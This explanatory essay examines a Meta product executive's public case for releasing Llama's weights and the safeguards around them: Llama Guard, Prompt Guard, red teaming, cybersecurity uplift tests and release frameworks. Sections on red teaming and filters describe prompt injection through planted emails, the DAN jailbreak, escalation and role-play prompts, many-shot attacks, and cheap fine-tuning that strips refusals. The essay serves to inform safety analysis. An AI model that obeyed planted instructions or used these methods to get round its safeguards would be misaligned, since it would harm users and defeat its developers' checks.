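# Ragavan Srinivasan on openness and safety in Meta's Llama models

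## Srinivasan's role at Meta and his public record on safety

Ragavan Srinivasan became a vice president of product at Meta in November 2023. He was responsible for the roadmap of Llama, Meta's family of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write and translate. Most leading AI companies kept their best models on their own servers, but Meta let people download Llama and run it themselves for free, and Srinivasan defended this practice in public. He claimed that a company can give away a powerful model and still expect people to use it safely, provided that safeguards surround the model and the developers who build on it can adjust them to suit their users. The obvious worry is that people who download the model can also remove the safeguards, though how serious this is depends on what they download.

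### Weights and what downloading them allows

A language model is mostly a long list of numbers. In training, the program predicts the next word of a text, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve similar predictions. Llama 3 was trained this way on more than 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). The resulting numbers are the model's weights, and they determine how it responds to anything a user types. Developers state a model's size as its number of parameters, which for practical purposes means its weights; the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion. In *How Meta wants to shape our digital future with open source AI* (2024), an interview on the podcast The TED AI Show, Srinivasan said weights are "basically how the model makes decisions", adding that he lacked a better way to describe them.

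Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access through an API, or application programming interface. The customer's software sends a prompt over the internet, and the company runs the model on its own machines and returns an answer. Because the weights stay on those machines, the company can screen prompts and answers, keep records, cut off a customer, or change the model at any time. A company that releases its weights for download loses these controls over each downloaded copy. The user can run the copy without an internet connection, duplicate it, share it and modify it.

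Changing a model usually means fine-tuning it, or training the finished model further on chosen data. Srinivasan's example was drug discovery. A general model is trained on what he called the consumer internet and captures little about protein sequences, so a research company trains it further on its own data. He argued that the company needs access to the model's "internal guts" to do this. He also described using the 405-billion-parameter model to help train a smaller one, which engineers call distillation, and sending easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. Other examples concerned privacy. A bank or hospital may not want its program code on someone else's server. One developer had connected Llama to the text messages on his laptop and could ask questions about them without any data leaving the machine, even on an aeroplane.

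Some of these examples are weaker than others. Srinivasan also mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up passages in a company's documents and gives them to the model along with the question. That also works with a model behind an API. Some sellers of closed models offer fine-tuning as a service too, although the customer has to hand over its data and never holds the altered weights. Only a downloaded model ensures that nobody else sees the data and nobody else can withdraw the model. But if no messages leave the laptop, Meta cannot tell when someone is using the model to write malware. Srinivasan rightly presented the privacy as a benefit but did not discuss this consequence.

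He and Meta call this kind of release "open source", but "open weights" is more exact, since Meta publishes the weights without the training data and attaches conditions. The Llama 3 licence, available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lets users copy, modify and redistribute the model without paying royalties. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Llama 2 came with a restriction on companies with more than 700 million monthly users, chiefly to deter Meta's large competitors. It also reports that the Open Source Initiative, which coined "open source", accused Meta in October 2024 of confusing users and "polluting" the term. When his interviewer raised the point that month, Srinivasan did not insist on the term. He said the old definition was written for software, while a model is a mixture of software, data and weights. He expected the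 community to settle on something new, much as it had devised Creative Commons licences when software licences proved a poor fit for books and pictures.

The dispute over the name matters less for safety than it may seem, because a person who wants to misuse the model needs only the weights. Withholding the training data does make a model harder to study and reproduce.

### From open-source software to Llama

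Srinivasan had worked around open software for most of his career. The fullest outline is The Org's *Ragavan Srinivasan*, a profile on a site of company organisation charts. It is a weak source, but no better one confirms his early jobs at Hewlett-Packard and VMware, which the profile describes as mainly concerned with open source, or the month he returned to Meta. It also lists him as a co-founder of Kids on Computers, a group that set up computer labs in developing countries.

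Srinivasan's years at Mozilla are better documented. He was a director of product at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, from 2009 to 2012, and in February 2012 he announced that a new app store would soon open to developers. Mozilla (2012) presented the store as the first market for apps that did not depend on any one device or operating system, because the apps would run on open web technologies. In a separate Mozilla post, Brendan Eich, one of Mozilla's leaders, named Srinivasan as the author of the announcement. Twelve years later, Srinivasan explained Llama by comparing it to browsers, an industry he had worked in. He said that closed browsers came first, open ones followed, and people moved to the open ones. The comparison supports a forecast about which products developers will adopt, but it has little bearing on safety, since an open browser does not give its users anything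 like the abilities that critics fear in a language model.

He then spent nine years at Facebook, from 2012 to the end of 2021, where he became head of product for Facebook AI. In January 2022 he moved to General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, which he left in September 2023. He was back at Meta two months later. It is uncertain whether he is still there. The Org's profile listed him in the post in August 2025. Zonebourse's *Ragavan Srinivasan*, a profile on a French-language finance site, lists no current position, but it also omits his return to Meta, so it is not evidence that he has left.

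Meta settled the question of open release while Srinivasan was away. It announced the first Llama on February 24, 2023 and, according to Surf Wiki, gave academic researchers and others access to the weights case by case. The full model leaked within weeks. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that posted it, with little success. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman that the attempt to keep Llama behind closed doors "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". In June, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to warn of fraud and malware. Meta's leaders argued over the next version in weekly calls. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, the head of the research lab, wanted a wide release, while other executives asked what would happen if someone used the model for a hacking spree. Zuckerberg decided to release it, and on July 18, 2023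 Meta published Llama 2 for research and commercial use.

"I wasn't here when some of these decisions happened", Srinivasan acknowledged on the podcast, adding that he had talked at length with people who were. His second-hand account describes less conflict than Goldman's. When the interviewer asked how much debate the leak and the later release set off inside Meta, Srinivasan talked about developers' unexpected enthusiasm and did not mention the executives who had objected. LeCun and Zuckerberg are therefore better sources on why Meta chose openness, though Srinivasan can speak to how Meta carried that choice forward.

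The releases under Srinivasan's product leadership began on April 18, 2024, with two smaller Llama 3 models. A version with more than 400 billion parameters was still in training, and Meta, unusually, did not commit to releasing it. The company said it would decide "when, whether, and how" to do so only after safety evaluations. That same day, Srinivasan gave the only press quotation from him that has surfaced, telling Goldman (2024) that the large model was "trending to be on par with some of the best-in-class proprietary models". The article, *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model*, first reported that Meta had already decided to release the large model, and *Fortune* had to correct it. Srinivasan's remark concerned only capability. Because reporters choose what to print, this doesn't show that he gave safety little thought, but the quotation adds nothing to his public record on safety.

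Meta did release the large model, as part of Llama 3.1, on July 23, 2024, according to the model card copied in Hugging Face's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*. Meta called it the first open model at the frontier, meaning level with the best closed ones. Llama 3.2 followed in September 2024 with four more models, the smallest of which had one billion parameters and could run on a phone. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, in versions named Scout and Maverick. It was still the latest Llama in January 2026, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Meta AI*. By July, Meta's chief technology officer was discussing what had gone wrong with it in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. Meta's newest models are called Muse instead of Llama.

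### The 2023 manifesto

Srinivasan's earliest known statement on AI safety is *A Manifesto for Responsible AI* (2023), which General Catalyst published in April of that year, during his time at the firm. *GC on AI*, the firm's round-up of its own writing, credits the manifesto to Chris Kauffman, Srinivasan, Carin Watson and Alex Momeni, and readers cannot tell which passages are his. The manifesto is also an investor's document. It invites founders who build safety tools to get in touch, and it recommends a product from Hive, a company it later lists among those the firm works with.

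Their central idea is a chain of responsibility with five links:

- Technologists, who build the models, must set guardrails for responsible access and use.
- Practitioners, who build products on those models, must strengthen the guardrails and add protections for their own users, whose intentions they can see more clearly.
- Consumers must moderate their own use and one another's.
- Policymakers and community leaders must protect safety and civil liberties without stifling innovation.
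- Investors must use their money and their votes to hold companies to all this.

The paper tests the chain on a deepfake, a fabricated video or voice clone of a real person. Someone built the model, someone else built the app, a viewer believed the clip and reposted it, a government had no rule against it, and a fund had paid for the technology. To consider who is to blame, the paper poses a question for each party, such as whether the technologists should have abandoned their research, whether consumers should have checked the clip before sharing it, and whether officials should have restricted internet access. It answers none of these questions and concludes that everyone shares responsibility.

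This is a fair description of how harm comes about, but it is limited as a guide to action because most of the remedies are extreme (abandon the research, never build the product, withhold the money) and the paper does not discuss which party could most easily have prevented the harm. Its division of labour between technologists and practitioners is useful because a model's maker cannot foresee every use, while the maker of a tutoring app knows that its users are students. Srinivasan made much the same argument about Llama in 2024, with students as one of his examples.

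Open weights strain the chain, however, because the manifesto makes technologists responsible for guardrails on access, and a company that offers its weights for download gives up most of its control over access. The manifesto also assumes that practitioners will add to the guardrails they receive. It does not consider a practitioner who removes them, although it does mention users who tricked ChatGPT into ignoring its safety rules with a prompt known as DAN, for "Do Anything Now".

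Two further recommendations anticipate his later position. The first is to think about responsibility from the first day, because safeguards are easier to build early. The second is a call for "accessible and open tools". The authors argue that rules only Google or Facebook can afford to follow will fail, because a young company has no staff to carry them out, so everyone must have the means to comply. They sort the tools they want into five categories, from fairness to alignment and safety, and cite early examples such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, which checks models for bias. They also note that an open tool improves as more people use it.

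None of this is an argument for open weights. The openness in the manifesto concerns tools, some of which it allows to be proprietary. Its first sentence names Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone could download, alongside ChatGPT and DALL-E, which ran only on OpenAI's servers, without distinguishing between them. Nor does it mention the Llama leak, then only weeks old. A reader could accept every line of the manifesto and still want the most capable models kept behind an API. Srinivasan argued publicly for releasing them only after he returned to Meta, when doing so was also part of his job.

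### The interview and the limits of the record

Nearly everything he is known to have said for that case comes from the podcast. The 50-minute episode, including advertisements, appeared on October 15, 2024, with Bilawal Sidhu as host. Metacast, a podcast app, generated the available transcript automatically and warns that it may contain inaccuracies. The transcript renders Llama as "Lama" throughout and cybersecurity "evals" (evaluations) as "evils", and it gets Srinivasan's name wrong. It also does not mark who is speaking, so readers have to infer where a question ends and an answer begins. The argument is still clear, but individual words are unreliable. TED offers its own transcripts, so his exact wording is best checked there or against the audio.

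Beyond the interview, the manifesto and the sentence in *Fortune*, ordinary searches turn up no talk, post or press quotation by Srinivasan on AI from 2023 to 2025, though social media posts or remarks at closed events may exist. Other people spoke for Llama more often. Sequoia Capital's *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B and the Democratization of Frontier Models* introduces Spisak, another product manager, as the leader of the team behind Llama. Engadget's *LlamaCon 2025 live* (2025) named Chris Cox, Manohar Paluri and Angela Fan in advance as keynote speakers at Meta's first Llama conference, held in April 2025. Someone else ran the AI trust and safety team, a product director whom Meta quoted in a feature on Llama 3.1 and identified only as Vincent G. Srinivasan was in charge of the product roadmap, and Meta's safety policies are not evidence of his personal views unless he publicly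 supported them.

Even the interview is only partly about safety, and much of it concerns Meta's chat assistant, its data centres and the commercial reasons for giving Llama away. Sidhu asked one direct question about misuse, and Srinivasan replied with a three-part account of safety, mostly about the filters developers can place around a model. Sidhu said this made sense and then asked why anyone should trust Meta. He never asked what would stop someone who had downloaded the weights from leaving the filters out.

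## Safety in the whole system and the role of Llama Guard

Late in the interview on The TED AI Show, Sidhu asked what measures prevent people from misusing models like Llama. Srinivasan said Meta thinks about safety in three ways:

- Developers should have the choice and control they need "to do the right thing".
- Safety is a property of the whole system, meaning the model and whatever surrounds it in a finished product.
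- Safety work is continuous. It begins when the team plans the next Llama and runs through development until the model ships in Meta's own consumer products.

Srinivasan spent most of his answer on system-level safety, which he called probably the most critical choice Meta had made. "Safety is a system problem and it's not just a model problem", he said. He argued that building all of it into the model would be very difficult and would leave developers with a model they could not easily adapt to products that need different limits, such as a tutoring app and a dating app for college students. Meta therefore trains "a fair amount" of safety into the model and supplies filters for the rest, which each developer sets to suit the product. The 2023 manifesto had proposed a similar division of labour but did not provide a tool for it.

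Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), published a month before the interview, helps explain the difficulty. Any content rule requires judgments, some of which will be wrong. Suppose a company forbids its model to help with scams, and a user asks how a Ponzi scheme works. Refusing is cautious, but it doesn't help a student or someone who suspects a fraud. A model strict enough to refuse that question will probably also turn away some people who want to protect themselves from identity theft. If Meta fixed the balance between caution and usefulness in training, every developer would inherit it. Meta also concedes in the guide that safeguards trained into a model are imperfect and that users may get around them, so even a careful developer needs a second layer.

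This argument is good for matters on which products reasonably differ, but weaker for dangers that no ordinary product needs to allow. Neither the tutor nor the dating app has any reason to explain how to make nerve gas, so the example gives Meta no reason to leave that refusal to developers. Srinivasan did not claim that Meta should, but he didn't explain which dangers the model itself must handle, or how well its training has to hold up once other people have the weights.

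### How Llama Guard works

The filter he named was Llama Guard, a language model that Meta fine-tuned solely to label text. A developer's software sends it a conversation, and it returns "safe" or "unsafe". If the label is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the hazard categories involved. The developer can use it to check the user's message before the main model receives it (an input filter) or the main model's answer before the user receives it (an output filter). Many developers use both.

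*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the tool, describes four parts of the text that the software sends to it: an instruction to judge either the user or the main model, a list of categories, the conversation, and the required form of the answer. The software includes the main model's reply only when checking an output, and it sends the user's side as well because a reply such as "about two hours" means little without the question.

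Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists fourteen categories for recent versions of Llama Guard, numbered S1 to S14. They include violent crimes (S1), specialised financial, medical or legal advice (S6), privacy (S7), weapons of mass destruction (S9), self-harm (S11) and sexual content (S12). Thirteen follow a scheme from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Meta added one for attacks on the tools that let a model run program code. Each category has a description in ordinary English. A developer can change the policy without retraining the filter by deleting a category, rewriting its description or adding a few sample conversations. For larger changes, the developer can also fine-tune the filter.

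Llama Guard responds to these edits because Inan and colleagues randomly removed categories from the list during training. When they removed the categories that an example violated, they changed its label to "safe". This trained the model to judge each conversation by the list supplied with it rather than by a fixed idea of harm. Developers can also choose how strictly to block content, since the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe" works as a score between 0 and 1. A cautious company can block everything above 0.3, while a more relaxed one can set the threshold at 0.7.

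### One request in two apps

Srinivasan did not work through his example, but these parts make it possible to do so. Suppose a student asks both apps to write a steamy message to his girlfriend.

The tutoring company has kept the sexual content category and widened its description to cover romantic messages. The input filter returns "unsafe" with the code S12, so the app doesn't send the request to Llama and instead displays a stock reply that it can only help with coursework.

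The dating company has narrowed the same category to explicit descriptions of sex. Its input filter returns "safe", so Llama drafts a message, and the app sends the request and the draft to the output filter. If the draft is merely playful, the student gets it. If it is explicit, the filter returns "unsafe", and the app withholds the draft and prompts Llama for a milder one.

Both companies can run identical copies of Llama and Llama Guard. Their systems differ in a few lines of English and in what each app does with the label. The dating app is looser in some respects, but its developer would want a strict privacy category to catch a user who asks for a match's home address. A tutoring app for nursing students would have to relax the category on medical advice, or the filter might block ordinary questions about doses. Both apps would keep the categories on child exploitation and weapons.

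In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did but also led to more refusals, according to the Llama Guard 4 model card, copied in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*. An output filter lets the main model try to answer a troubling message well. If a student tells the tutor she has thought about hurting herself, a blunt input filter could cut her off with a stock reply when the model might have directed her to help.

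Srinivasan also said that the two apps would need different tones. Developers set the tone by instructing or fine-tuning the main model. Llama Guard cannot set it because it only labels text.

### How often the filter is right

Meta published Llama Guard in December 2023, a month after Srinivasan returned to the company, and Inan and colleagues thank him in their paper as one of their executive sponsors. The first version had six categories and was built on the smallest Llama 2 model. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses for it, and a quarter of these were used for testing. The filter caught 86% of the unsafe prompts, and 88% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 25% of the same unsafe prompts, but the comparison was uneven because the test used Meta's categories and OpenAI had built its service around others. Some categories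 were also very small. Self-harm had 89 prompts, which leaves about 22 for the test.

A test on OpenAI's own data is more relevant to Srinivasan's argument. On a measure where 1 is perfect, OpenAI's service scored 0.856. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 when the researchers substituted OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 when they also added a few examples. So a developer can move the filter towards another organisation's policy by changing the categories and adding examples, though the gain on this test was modest.

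Llama Guard 3, from July 2024, was the current version at the time of the interview. Llama Guard 4 followed in April 2025 and can check images as well as text. The table gives Meta's results for output filtering. The 2024 figures come from Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, a model card in Microsoft's cloud catalogue. The 2025 figures come from the Llama Guard 4 card, which reports Llama Guard 3's results only as differences from Llama Guard 4's, so the two Llama Guard 3 rows for 2025 were calculated by subtraction.

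| Filter and test | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 2024 test, English | 93% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3, 2024 test, other languages | 81% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 2025 test, English | 65% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 3, 2025 test, other languages | 45% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 4, 2025 test, English | 69% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 4, 2025 test, other languages | 43% | 3% |

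The rate for Llama Guard 3 in English fell from 93% to about 65% because Meta ran the same filter on a different test. Developers therefore can't count on either figure in a real product. Still, on the more recent test, Meta's newest filter missed about three in ten unsafe responses in English and more than half in the seven other languages.

Llama Guard can also produce many false alarms. Suppose an app gives 1,000 answers, of which 10 are unsafe. At the 2025 English rates, Llama Guard 4 would catch about 7 of the 10 and would also flag about 109 harmless answers. Everyday conversation is probably easier to judge than a test set, so the real numbers may be better, but a company facing so many false alarms might be tempted to loosen the filter or turn it off. Meta warns that Llama Guard 3 may increase refusals of harmless prompts.

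Specialised policies have proved harder for Llama Guard. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests filters against the rules of particular fields, and one set of its tests is based on the European Union's AI Act. On a score out of 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, the first Llama Guard averaged 0.13 on that set and the second 0.48. Both versions are older than the one Srinivasan was describing. A competing filter, LLM Guard, scored only 0.51, so the weakness was not unique to Meta. A bank or a hospital would still need to test its own version of Llama Guard before relying on it.

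### Purple Llama and the later tools

Llama Guard is part of Purple Llama, a project for openly released safety tools. Meta announced the project in December 2023. At launch it consisted of Llama Guard, an earlier edition of the *Responsible Use Guide* and CyberSecEval, Meta's tests of cybersecurity risk. Srinivasan did not mention Purple Llama by name.

In *Announcing Purple Llama*, the software developer Simon Willison complained that Meta had barely addressed prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Willison found one mention of it in Meta's guide, with a definition that confused it with attempts to get around content rules. He suspected that Meta, like everyone else, did not know how to fix it.

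Meta released Prompt Guard, a small classifier, with Llama 3.1 to catch attacks that Llama Guard could miss. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) explains that it sorts incoming text into three groups: harmless text, injections, and jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to override a model's safety training. Meta's definition was correct here, but the guide it published two months later still used the confused one. Llama Guard could miss an email telling an assistant to forward a user's files, because the email need not contain anything hateful, sexual or violent.

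Meta released LlamaFirewall six months after the interview. Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) describes it as a way to coordinate several guards around one system. It is meant mainly for agents, models that take actions such as browsing or running code. It includes an improved Prompt Guard, a scanner for insecure code, and an experimental check of the agent's written reasoning for signs that an attacker has changed its goal.

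These tools fit Srinivasan's idea of safety as a system, but they weaken his claim that Meta's approach was possible only with an open model. He argued that with an API, the provider makes the choice for everyone. Yet Chennabasappa, a researcher at Meta, told Help Net Security that LlamaFirewall works with "any AI system, open or closed", provided developers can add security measures to it. Llama Guard can also be used with a closed model. A company that rents one can check its customers' messages before sending them on, and check the answers that come back. It cannot loosen refusals that the provider has trained into the model, so an open model does give it more control. But the tutoring and dating apps mainly need an open filter, and Meta could have published Llama Guard while keeping Llama on its own servers. Inan and colleagues made the case for an open filter when they criticised existing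 moderation services for having fixed policies and offering access only through an API.

### People who do not want the filters

A tutoring company has good reasons to use these safeguards. It has customers and a reputation to protect, and the filters save it from building its own. They also protect it from malicious customers, since a student who asks the tutor for malware cannot switch the filters off.

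Someone determined to get malware doesn't need the tutoring app, though. The filters are separate programs, so a person who downloads Llama can run it without them. The refusals trained into the model are also a weak barrier, because people can remove them easily. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including several versions of Llama, and found that none reliably kept its refusals.

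Srinivasan's answer mostly doesn't address this person. Choice and control help developers who want to do the right thing, but whoever runs the system decides what it includes. Even the continuous process, as he described it, ends in Meta's own products and does not reach the copies that other people have downloaded.

He gave a partial reply when he mentioned cloud companies. Many developers use Llama through a cloud provider, he said, and these providers have the safeguards and deploy them too. Meta named Amazon's AWS, NVIDIA and Databricks as partners in supplying safety tools along with Llama, and NVIDIA offers Llama Guard 4 on its own site. Providers' safeguards matter most for the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run 405 billion parameters, and a company that hosts the model has much the same controls as one that sells a closed model through an API. But Srinivasan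 did not say whether customers could decline the safeguards. The smallest Llama models can also run without a cloud provider, and a person can rent bare machines and load the weights onto them, in which case the provider may never handle a prompt.

Meta replied more directly in March 2024, in comments to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which was studying open weights. It argued that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do. Meta wrote that closed models can leak or be stolen, so secrecy creates "an illusion of security", and that equally capable open models were already available. It also accepted that some models should stay closed. It had restricted Audiobox, which generates speech, to a small group of researchers because people might use it to impersonate others, and it had not openly released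 a model that reconstructs images from brain activity.

This answers the concern about malicious users better than any argument about filters, and Llama's leak in 2023 lends it some support. But if the weights are safe to publish because they add little danger, the protection comes from Meta's judgment before release and has little to do with Llama Guard. Meta has to judge correctly the first time, and a model that passes today may look more dangerous once people attach better tools to it. The possibility of theft also doesn't make closed release equivalent to open release, since a company can guard against theft instead of inviting people to download the weights.

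More recent research instead tries to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a model that refuses a request still has the knowledge, whereas a model that never acquired it would have to learn it from the beginning. The team, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Software first searched for suspect terms from a list that the researchers had drafted with a Llama model. The stricter version of the filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a classifier to keep some harmless documents that would otherwise have been discarded from the last stage of training.

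The filtered models did poorly on questions related to biological threats and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as earlier defences had withstood. However, they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. No defence the team tried withstood a combination of further training and supplied information. Hossain and colleagues warn that inventors of such defences often report far more resistance than outside testers later find. In their own tests, they defeated most of the current defences that developers apply after the main training.

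Removing knowledge from the training data puts safety back into the model, and Srinivasan thought that building too much safety into the model would make Llama inflexible. This worry looks exaggerated for most developers, since a tutoring or dating app would hardly need the missing virology. It is more serious for drug discovery, his own example of why companies need the weights, because a vaccine laboratory might need the documents that the filter discards. The laboratory could restore the knowledge by training the model on its own data, but a malicious user with enough data and patience could try the same.

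## Testing before release and the rules for users

Anyone who downloads Llama can leave out the filters, so Meta's best chance to deal with a dangerous model is before release. After that, it can rely on little more than the licence. On The TED AI Show, Srinivasan described safety as a continuous process that "you don't just bolt on at the end". He said each release comes with cybersecurity "evals", but did not describe the tests or their results.

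In the interview, Srinivasan did not mention red teaming or the acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses and which a person accepts with the Llama licence. No public statement by him on either is known. Meta uses both, and his argument relies on them because a continuous safety process depends on the quality of its tests.

### How Meta red-teamed Llama

In red teaming, testers try to make a model behave harmfully so that its developer can fix the weaknesses before others exploit them. Before Srinivasan returned, Meta used employees, contract workers and outside firms to red-team Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023), the technical paper on that model, reports that prompts that drew a harmful answer from the smallest version fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour over several rounds of testing and fixes.

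The Llama 3 team included specialists in cybersecurity, attacks on machine learning and responsible AI, along with people who knew the languages and customs of particular markets. Four of its members described their work at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. According to the abstract of their talk, *Taming the Beast* (Pavlova and Evtimov, 2024), one of the four had spent more than six years leading the team that stages conventional cyberattacks on Meta itself. They also built software agents that attacked the model automatically over several turns of conversation. Outside experts helped with the most serious hazards. Meta says the risks it tested for in Llama 3.1 included cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, child safety and the leaking of private information.

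*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on Llama 3 and 3.1, describes how testers got harmful responses from the models. Long conversations produced more harmful answers than single questions. A tester could start with something nearly harmless and ask for slightly more each time, and once the model had given one bad answer, it often gave more. Testers sometimes succeeded by adding the word "hypothetically", giving the model a character to play, or mixing two languages in one prompt. Early versions would also run a harmful web search if the tester bundled it with innocent ones.

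Meta used these findings to write new test questions and training examples. In one case, testers filled a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered dangerous questions, and the model tended to follow the pattern. Meta trained it on examples of safe behaviour after such exchanges, and reports that this largely neutralised the attack, even when the prompt contained 256 exchanges. Developers had also complained that Llama 2 refused innocent questions, so Meta (2024) trained Llama 3 to distinguish "How do I kill a computer program?" from a question about killing a neighbour. The company then repeated its tests to check the changes.

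This supports Srinivasan's claim that Meta did not leave safety to the end. But the red team concentrated on prompt attacks, which it considered the most likely in the real world. That is sensible for a chat service, where attackers can only send prompts. When the weights are open, attackers can also fine-tune the model, and training it to resist clever prompts does not protect against that.

### CyberSecEval 3

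At the time of the interview, Meta's current cybersecurity evaluations were CyberSecEval 3, published with Llama 3.1. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) covers eight risks. Four affect an app's developers and users, for example when a coding assistant suggests insecure code. The other four affect third parties, such as the target of a hack, and filters help less with these because the person running the model may be the attacker.

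The most informative test measured uplift, or how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the resources they already had. Of the 62 Meta employees who volunteered, half were experts in offensive security, and the rest had technical jobs but no such expertise. Each had an hour to break into a practice system on Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, using the internet and ordinary search engines. They then had another hour for a different challenge of similar difficulty, this time with Llama 3.1 405B as well. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed, from scouting the network to gaining higher privileges, and how long each phase took.

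Novices completed 22% more phases with the model and saved about nine minutes per phase, while experts completed 6% fewer phases with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could easily explain both. No novice finished either challenge.

Meta said its cybersecurity tests had not detected "a meaningful uplift". This is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean there was no uplift. Results varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. A 22% gain for beginners might be real. Everyone also did the challenge without AI first, so practice may have made the model look more helpful than it was, while volunteers who felt they should let it finish its long answers may have lost time. The study is good evidence that Llama 3.1 did not turn beginners into capable hackers within an hour, but weak evidence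 about smaller gains or longer use.

In the phishing test, a language model played an employee with an invented job and interests, and the model under test tried to persuade this employee to open a malicious file or reveal company secrets. Another model graded 250 conversations for each system, and four people checked a small sample on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 2.90, Llama 3.1 405B 2.62 and Mixtral, another open model, 1.53. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama could help to scale up moderately convincing phishing, but was unlikely to pose a greater risk than models already available. That conclusion compares Llama with other AI and doesn't address whether a criminal does better with Llama than without any AI. In Meta's technical report, the automated judge rated 24% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama's attempts as successful and only 14% of the much larger 405B's, which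 may be because a simulated victim is a poor guide to what fools people.

In the third test, Llama acted alone. It wrote and ran commands on one machine to attack a Windows server with known weaknesses, following the stages of a ransomware attack. It was good at finding open ports and network services, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. Wan and colleagues report 85 runs; *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 20 for the 70B model and 23 for the 405B. Wan and colleagues also warn that Llama might have been a better attacker with fine-tuning, more elaborate prompting or software that helps a model plan and use tools. They had not tried these methods, which are open to anyone who downloads the weights.

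CyberSecEval 4 followed in April 2025 with a focus on defence. It added AutoPatchBench, which tests whether a model can repair security flaws in code, and CyberSOCEval, built with the security company CrowdStrike, which tests how well a model can help analysts investigate attacks. These additions do not update the 2024 findings on attackers. Models have become much better at long computer tasks since then, so the failures of Llama 3.1 are not a reliable guide to current AI.

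### The version Meta tested

A week after the release of Llama 3.1, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, credited Meta with testing for catastrophic risks but argued that it had tested the wrong version of the model. As far as the group could tell, Meta had run these tests only on the version trained to refuse dangerous requests. The group called this "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". Researchers had already stripped the safety training from a Llama 2 model for about $200.

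A company that keeps its weights private can reasonably test the model with its refusals in place, since that is the version its customers will use. With open weights, the relevant version is the most dangerous one that a determined person could make from the download. A test may find no uplift because the model refuses to answer questions about nerve agents, but that finding no longer holds once somebody removes the refusals.

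The criticism does not apply to one of the tests. Wan and colleagues ran the phishing simulation on "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3, without the usual safety training, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. They do not say they used these versions for the hacking study or the autonomous attacks. They describe those results as "without guardrail mitigations", but by guardrails they mean separate filters such as Llama Guard.

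Meta's technical report does not answer the objection on chemical and biological weapons, where the stakes are highest. Two-person teams with little or moderate training had six hours to plan a fictitious attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, a tool for running code, and hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts scored the plans for qualities such as accuracy and the chance of avoiding detection, and Meta found no significant uplift. The added tools made this a more demanding test than one using an ordinary chatbot. But the report does not specify whether the model still had its refusals, how many teams took part, or what they scored. Two months later, Meta wrote that it had assessed the risks of the "fine-tuned" Llama 3.2 models, which suggests but does not prove that it did the same for 3.1. Although the Center for AI Policy did not show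 that Llama 3.1 was dangerous, it identified a question that Meta should have answered before offering this study as a reason to release the weights.

### How Meta decides whether to release a model

Meta released Llama 3.1 before it had published a rule for release decisions. It published one in February 2025, the *Frontier AI Framework*, which covers its most advanced models (Meta, 2025). The process resembles the one Srinivasan had described four months earlier. While planning a model, staff predict its abilities and choose comparable models to measure it against. They test it during training, add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. A leadership team then approves the release or asks for more work.

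The decision depends on threat scenarios, which are steps towards a catastrophe that Meta can simulate. In one, a small group with little training learns to carry out complex biological procedures. In another, software breaks into a well-defended company without any human help. Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds the risk that people lose control of an AI system. *Meta’s Advanced AI Scaling Framework Is a Sign*, a post on the minor website CalcSnippets, dates the announcement to April 8, 2026.

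| Risk level | 2025 framework | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Further development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one that Meta cannot mitigate. Continue only with proven safeguards. |
| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable a scenario. Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only once safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. |
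| Moderate | No significant uplift. Release. | No substantial contribution. Deploy. |

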